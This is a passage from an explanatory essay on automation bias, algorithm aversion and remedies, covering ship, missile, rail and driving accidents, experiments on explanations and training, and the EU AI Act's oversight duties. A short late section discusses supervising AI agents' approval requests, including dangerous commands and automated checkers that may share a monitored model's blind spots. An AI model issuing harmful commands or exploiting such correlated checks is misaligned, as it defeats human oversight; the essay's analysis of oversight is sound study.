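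A depth alarm might also have prevented the accident. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship, but it was still at zero, the setting for harbours. The NTSB estimates that the usual setting could have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. However, he had already disregarded the lights and the missing buoy, so he might not have acted on the alarm either.

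Under the checking rule, the officers had little excuse for not using the Loran-C receiver. Suppose an officer already in the chart room needed a minute to read it, and that minute was worth $10. With $7 million at stake, comparing it with the GPS was worthwhile if doing so had at least a 1 in 700,000 chance of preventing the loss. The officers may have thought the chance was even smaller, since the GPS had worked well on the ship for over three years.

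The cruise line had helped to create this confidence. STN Atlas offered classroom and simulator training, but the company bought none. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job, during routine operation, so he probably had little practice in recognising its failures. Previous GPS trouble had usually made the map jump and set off the loud alarm, which may have taught the officers that no alarm meant good data. The NTSB compares this to what Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry called a "primary/backup inversion" in 1980, in which people stop watching the main indicator and rely on the backup warning. The company had even moved the antenna that February to reduce the earlier trouble, and its cable now ran where someone could trip over it. (The NTSB couldn't determine why the cable came loose.)

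The NTSB listed the probable cause as the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The crew of an air-defence battery may have only seconds to notice an error, whereas the officers of the Royal Majesty had more than a day. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, discuss the US Army's Patriot system, which tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them with or without a person's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

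The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating procedures that did not suit the mission. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made that mode the default, citing the very short time available to stop a ballistic missile. If the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, however, the crew has only as much time to act as it would against a real missile.

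In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. This was a commission error, but the operator may not have had the time or information to do better. Critics also faulted the training for emphasising rote drills over judgement. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher as saying that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

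Kahn and colleagues contrast Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis, a similar system whose training and procedures favour human decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes used Aegis to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. Giving people more control did not prevent this disaster, but a few incidents from different conflicts can't show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer.

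An agency can learn more by examining many accidents together. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The agency examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more alerts and controls, and the following April the agency began investigating whether the changes worked. With so many crashes, it is hard to blame one unusually careless driver, but the count alone can't show how much risk Autopilot added.

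### Alarms that operators disable

In these accidents people relied on automation too much, but operators also abandon it. On 4 January 1987, three Conrail locomotives passed warning signals near Chase, Maryland, and entered the path of an Amtrak passenger train. The collision killed 16 people and injured 174. The Associated Press reported in *Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says* (1987) that investigators had found tape over a whistle in the lead Conrail cab that could have warned the engineer to slow down. Some engineers told investigators that crews occasionally muffled the whistle because it was annoying. It essentially duplicated the signal lights in the cab, so a crew watching the lights lost little by silencing it.

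This crew was not watching the signals. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety Panel Cites Drugs in Train Wreck* reports that the NTSB gave the probable cause as the engineer's impairment from marijuana and possibly alcohol. An extract from the NTSB's report on the website US Deadly Events lists the muted whistle as one of four contributing factors, along with the crew's failure to carry out a required test of the cab signals. The engineer denied having taped the whistle. If he was telling the truth, someone else had disabled this backup, perhaps at a time when it wasn't needed.

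The psychologist Robert Sorkin had similar cases in mind when he asked, in a 1988 article, why people were turning off alarms. According to the summary by Stanton et al. in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Sorkin suggested that people regularly disabled warnings in locomotives, aircraft and process plants, including warnings of life-threatening events. He attributed this to frequent alarms, unpleasant sounds and false alarms. An obituary in Acoustics Today, *Robert Daniel Sorkin* (2019), adds that he traced the false alarms to the thresholds designers chose, much as Parasuraman and Riley later did. His account explains why a sensible operator might silence an alarm, but it gives examples rather than rates.

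People can abandon an alarm system without switching it off. A 2010 New York Times article, quoted on barfblog, reports that train dispatchers on the Washington subway had been ignoring 9,000 alarms a week before a crash that killed nine people. That is more than one alarm every 70 seconds, day and night, so a dispatcher who investigated each one would have had no time for other work.

### Drivers who switch off lane warnings

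The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, has measured how often drivers switch warnings off by checking the settings of cars brought to dealers for servicing. A lane-departure warning sounds or vibrates when a car leaves its lane without signalling. The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017) reports that only a third of 184 Hondas in an early study had this warning on, though all but one had forward-collision warning on. In a larger study of 938 vehicles from nine manufacturers, lane warnings were on in 51% and blind-spot monitoring in 99%.

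Drivers were therefore rejecting a particular warning, not automated warnings in general. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) notes that lane warnings occur much more often in normal driving than collision warnings, partly because many people change lanes without signalling. A driver who meant to change lanes sees such an alert as a false alarm, although the designer considers it correct.

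Many of these drivers were giving up a useful aid. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports that cars with lane-departure warning had 11% fewer crashes of the relevant kinds and 21% fewer such crashes with injuries. These averages include cars in which the driver had switched the system off. If half the drivers had done so, and the system worked equally well for everyone else, it would reduce all relevant crashes by about 22% when switched on. A driver would never notice this benefit, because they can't tell when a warning has prevented a crash, but they hear the beeping on every trip.

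By 2023, lane systems were on in 87% of the 2,384 vehicles that Cox and colleagues checked. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* says that manufacturers have largely solved the problem of annoying alerts. Many newer systems gently steer the car back instead of only warning the driver, and most manufacturers in the 2023 sample used a vibrating steering wheel instead of a sound.

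Better design probably explains much of the increase, but the two studies covered different manufacturers and models, and in 2023 the rate still ranged from 56% to 99% by manufacturer. Systems were also on more often when drivers had to use a settings menu rather than a button to switch them off. Some drivers may have left a system on because finding the setting was too much trouble, so a system being on doesn't necessarily mean that the driver accepted its warnings.

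The same study found audible speeding alerts switched on in only 14% of the cars that offered them. In an earlier IIHS survey, over 60% of drivers said they would be open to keeping such an alert on. Some owners may never have found the option in the menu, so this gap can't all be counted as abandonment.

### Agencies that withdraw a tool

When a public agency withdraws a tool, it decides for every supervisor, including those who were using the tool well. In December 2017 the Chicago Tribune reported that the Illinois child-welfare department was ending its use of software that scored children's risk of death or serious injury. The department's director said the software wasn't predicting the bad cases. It had given little warning about several children who died, while giving more than 4,100 others a 90% or greater chance of death or serious injury.

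The missed deaths alone would be weak grounds for withdrawal. A tool that identified 80% of children in grave danger would be very useful, but it would still miss one in five, and some of those cases would make the news. The high scores are better evidence of a poor tool. If they had been accurate, about 3,700 of the children who received them would have been killed or badly hurt. Neither reason is enough to judge whether withdrawing the software made children safer, because that requires comparing it with caseworkers deciding without it.

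In 2022 Oregon's human services department told staff that, to reduce disparities in which families it investigated, it would stop using a screening algorithm inspired by the one in Allegheny County. The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press reported concerns about racial disparities in the Allegheny tool. An agency can reasonably withdraw an accurate tool that distributes investigations unfairly, so this decision is not evidence of algorithm aversion.

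Neither case clearly shows an agency abandoning a useful tool because of a visible error. To show that, researchers would need to know how many mistakes the agency made with the tool and how many it made after withdrawing it. The lane-departure warnings come closer, because there is evidence that they prevented crashes. But drivers gave them up mainly because the warnings frequently irritated them, rather than because of one memorable failure.

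### Whether complacency explains accidents

The NTSB cited the 1993 simulator experiment on complacency to help explain why the Royal Majesty's officers monitored their equipment poorly. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to this kind of explanation in a 2004 paper on "folk models" in human factors, arguing that "complacency" replaces one label with another without identifying a mechanism. After an accident, an investigator knows which display mattered and finds that nobody was watching it. Calling the crew complacent then adds nothing, and no observation could disprove the label, because any missed warning counts as evidence for it.

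Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to this and related criticism in 2008. They argued that researchers can define and measure concepts such as trust and complacency separately from the outcome they are meant to explain, and can use them to make predictions that experiments could contradict. For example, people in the 1993 experiment might have monitored a consistently reliable aid as well as one whose reliability varied, but they monitored it less well.

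The reply is a successful defence of the laboratory research, but it does not justify the label in most accident reports. Experimenters can compare groups and record where people look, but the NTSB had no record of how often the officers looked at the receiver, and no comparable crew with a less reliable receiver.

Much of what happened on the Royal Majesty can also be explained without complacency. The master was still monitoring the ship's progress when he required hourly plots, asked about the buoys and kept visiting the bridge, but he mistakenly trusted checks that all drew on the same faulty source. An officer who watched the console map continuously would have seen nothing wrong. The default mode, the drills and the lack of time also explain more of what the Patriot operators did than a general tendency to trust machines does.

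The second officer is harder to defend. He knew he had not seen the buoy, the master's standing orders required him to report that, and the lookouts had told him about lights that did not belong there. He could have recognised these problems without knowing how the voyage would end, so "overreliance" is a fair description of his conduct, but it doesn't explain it. Records from the ship's uneventful voyages might have helped explain it. If its officers had compared the two receivers every hour in 1992 and gradually stopped as the GPS proved reliable, complacency would be a good explanation. If nobody had taught them to make the comparison, their training would be mainly at fault.

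## Trials of ways to improve supervision

The Royal Majesty's second officer learned the ship's navigation system while it was working normally. Seeing it fail in training might have taught him to check it, and researchers have tested this kind of training along with many other remedies. A good trial counts both the wrong recommendations people accept and the right ones they reject, because a remedy that makes people reject more of all recommendations would look successful if the trial counted only the wrong ones accepted.

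### Training in which the system fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 23 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it failed during training by raising no alarm for two of ten faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed another.

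When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to respond in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen it miss faults in training. At the second miss the two groups did about equally well, presumably because the warned students had learned from the first. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, about three-quarters of the students accepted it, with no difference between the groups. Seeing the aid miss faults had taught students to watch the system when the aid was silent, but not to check its diagnoses.

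An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alert. Training therefore needs to include each important kind of failure.

A failure during the work itself can have a similar effect. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 students a similar aid that made a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Of the students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis at the start, 5% accepted this one, compared with 20% of the others. Only 11 students accepted it in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Five of the 11 had opened every reading needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong, so training them to check more would not have helped. Four of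 those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That seems right if "prevent" means "eliminate", but seeing automation fail does reduce some errors. Neither of these two experiments measured how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so any harm from the extra wariness is unknown.

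### Planted test cases

An employer can also regularly expose supervisors to failures. In airport security, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then reports whether the screener caught them. A hospital could similarly plant wrong recommendations among real ones, as long as it stopped any that a physician accepted from reaching a patient.

If a system errs once in 1,000 cases, a supervisor may go for weeks without finding an error. Planting one wrong recommendation in every 100 would give supervisors much more frequent feedback and let the employer measure how many errors they catch. It would also make supervisors somewhat more accountable. Accountability reduced automation bias in students but had no significant effect on pilots.

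The risk is that supervisors will come to see the system as ten times less reliable than it is and reject more of its correct recommendations. The experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues is encouraging, but it tested the effect of only one early failure, in a session of at most two hours. Anthropic's experiment with a planted command didn't test whether encountering such a command made people more careful afterwards.

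### Requiring an answer first, or a delay

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before they accept advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the simplest designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three designs meant to make them think, they had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

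These three designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 64% to 48%, and no design did significantly better than the others. But overall, people picked the right ingredient about equally often, 57% of the time with the three designs and 56% with the simpler ones. The published averages imply that the three designs raised accuracy from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

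When the AI is right 75% of the time, the gain and the loss nearly cancel. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, the designs would have prevented about one error per 100 cases and caused about five. On these figures, the designs are worth using only when the AI is right less than about 80% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using them only in the few cases where they are likely to help, which would require a way to predict where the AI is wrong.

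People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Participants in a 15-minute study can't do much about a system that annoys them, but a physician who has to wait 30 seconds for every suggestion may stop using the system.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Many experiments found that explanations didn't help people notice bad advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that reading the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. Such explanations don't make checking easier, so under the checking rule they shouldn't change how often people check.

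Across five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained each suggestion by highlighting a route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, which are laborious to solve, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy, so people weren't just rejecting more suggestions.

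Written directions ("left, up, right") that people had to trace through the maze themselves didn't reduce overreliance. When the highlighted route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Paying a bonus of 50 cents rather than one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, as the checking rule predicts when errors cost more.

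The mazes were a favourable case, because every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route. But a language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested such arguments on 308 people, who each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, links to sources, both or neither.

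| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Sources | 68% | 27% |
| Both | 77% | 20% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources were the only addition that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People accepted 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contradicted itself.

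Designers may still have good reason to include explanations. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did here, they would end up with the right answer in 77% of cases with explanations and sources together, 75% with explanations alone and 71% with sources alone. Sources alone would give the most right answers only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. They could still be the best choice for a more reliable system if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

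### Displayed confidence and disclaimers

People could use a system's reported confidence to decide which recommendations to check. One of the simple designs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment added the AI's confidence to the explanation whenever the AI was unsure, but people did no better with it than with the explanation alone.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o, half of it bad. About 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities, first alone and then with the advice. One version highlighted the words to which the model had given the lowest probability when generating them. Another gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer. On the logic questions, both versions helped people resist wrong advice. They also seemed to make people reject more right advice, though this could be due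 to chance.

Only one version, a plain disclaimer reminding people to verify the information, significantly improved the balance between the two, and only on the logic questions. None of the versions significantly improved people's final accuracy. Each person answered only two questions of each type, so the disclaimer had little time to become familiar. A similar reminder, repeated with every instruction, had no significant effect on Skitka's students.

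A language model's expressed confidence is useful only if it tracks accuracy, and it often doesn't. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65% of answers that expressed certainty. A model that sounds certain when it is wrong would therefore mislead people more than one that gives no sign of its confidence.

Most of these trials used questions with right and wrong answers, but people often use language models to write. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on a writing assistant presented as having values. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the assistant's suggestions were.

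### Letting people adjust a forecast

Remedies for underreliance risk making people follow bad recommendations more too. The best-known remedy, tested in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), is to let people change an algorithm's forecasts a little. Participants forecast students' percentile scores in mathematics or ranked US states by number of airline passengers. They learned the statistical model's average error, then chose whether to use its forecasts or their own for all 20 paid forecasts.

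| Study | Could not change the model's forecasts | Could change each one slightly | Could change any 10 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (288 people, scores) | 32% chose the model | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| 2 (1,040 people, airlines) | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) | 77% |

A third study, with 816 people, varied how far people could change a model's forecasts. When they could not change the forecasts, 47% of people chose to use the model. That share was 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. On average, people with a limit of 10 moved the forecasts by only 5 percentiles, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3.

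People who could make small changes were also more accurate in Studies 1 and 3, because more of them used the model. Letting people rewrite ten forecasts improved accuracy less reliably. In Study 2, as many people used the model when they could do this as when they could make small changes, but they made large changes and were about as inaccurate as the group that could make none.

A tight limit on adjustments works well when the model is better than the person and its errors are moderate, but it doesn't protect against gross errors. A physician who could change a recommended dose by only 2% might be happier to use the software, but could not correct a tenfold overdose. To guard against such errors, a designer could let users either make small adjustments or reject the recommendation outright, but these studies didn't test that combination.

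In the first three studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose whether to use the model before seeing its forecasts. In a fourth study, with 818 people, the researchers had everyone use the model for ten forecasts, then showed them how well they had done. People who had been free to modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose it again.

Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in the conference poster *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that experience with a decision aid reduced people's trust in it and that being able to customise the aid made no significant difference. This is a reason not to assume that every kind of control will overcome algorithm aversion, but it doesn't contradict the earlier result, because people can use an aid more without trusting it more. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first three studies, letting people adjust the forecasts greatly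 increased their use of the model but did not notably change their stated confidence in it.

### Telling people that an algorithm learns

Some people avoid algorithms because they assume that algorithms will keep making the same mistakes. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Watch Me Improve*, found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know, but differently on advisers they had seen err. When people were shown that an adviser could learn, this offset the effect of having seen it err. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 people, who used algorithms more in financial and health tasks when the algorithms were labelled as "learning". Once the advice was accurate enough, further gains in accuracy also increased use more when the algorithm had this label.

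The "learning" label is a good remedy when it is true and the algorithm is already better than the person. But many deployed systems don't learn from the cases their supervisors see, and change only when the developer releases an update. Labeling one of these as "learning" would encourage people to forgive errors that will happen again.

### Changing what people have to review

All these remedies leave the supervisor with the same number of recommendations to review. Developers of AI agents are trying to reduce that number by asking for approval less often, asking people to approve a plan rather than each step, or having software check each action first.

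There is little evidence that people review requests more carefully when they have fewer to answer. In Yan's experiment, answering fewer requests did not make people better at refusing the harmful ones. Nobody has established how many of the plans that Claude Code's users reject should have been rejected, or how many harmful steps people would catch by reading a plan.

An automated check could still help by sending the supervisor fewer requests, with a larger share of them dangerous. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 5 of them dangerous, and the check sends the supervisor 4 of the dangerous ones and 10 harmless ones. A supervisor who refuses 60% of the dangerous requests they see, as Yan's participants did, would stop 2.4 on average. A supervisor who saw all 1,000 requests and, like Anthropic's testers, refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones would stop 0.7. But a very careful supervisor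 who saw all 1,000 and refused 90% of the dangerous ones could stop 4.5, more than the 4 that the check sends.

The check also has to fail in different cases from the agent. The Royal Majesty's position alarm did not, because it relied on the same readings as the receiver it was meant to check. Similarly, a language model that checks another with similar training may well approve a harmful command that the other mistakenly classed as reasonable.

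Another proposal is to intervene only when a person seems to be relying too much on the system. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns of behaviour associated with overreliance, as a first step towards software that detects it in real time. A prompt shown only when the software detects overreliance would interrupt people less than a delay before every answer, but the study doesn't test such a prompt.

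### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, termed "automation bias" in the article. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

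Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date in force.

Awareness alone helps little, as Bahner and colleagues found with the students they only warned. The two-person rule looks more promising, but its effect depends on how independent the two people's errors are. If each would accept a wrong match half the time and their errors are unrelated, both will accept it a quarter of the time. If the same resemblance misleads both, the second person adds almost no protection. In Skitka's study, students working in pairs followed as many wrong instructions as those working alone.

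The policy researcher Ben Green made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they depend on people judging an algorithm's output and overriding it in the right cases, which people mostly cannot do well. The policies may do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm and lets it blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan.

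One reply is that people's ability to oversee a system depends on their circumstances. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught some wrong scores because they could look up the correct history, and people in the maze experiment caught errors when the explanation made them obvious. Article 14 puts duties on designers as well as overseers, so it could encourage better conditions for oversight. In 2023, the legal scholar Johann Laux accepted that overseers are unreliable but argued that institutions can plan for this, as democracies do by limiting and checking officials' power. A right to override also lets people correct injustices that the designers did not foresee, even if most overrides are no better than chance.

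These replies show that oversight can work, but Green's demand for evidence still seems right, because the same remedy can help with one system and do harm with another. Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch or how many correct recommendations they may reject. Before adopting a system, an agency could measure both by giving its own staff a realistic mix of correct and incorrect recommendations and comparing their decisions with those they make without the system.
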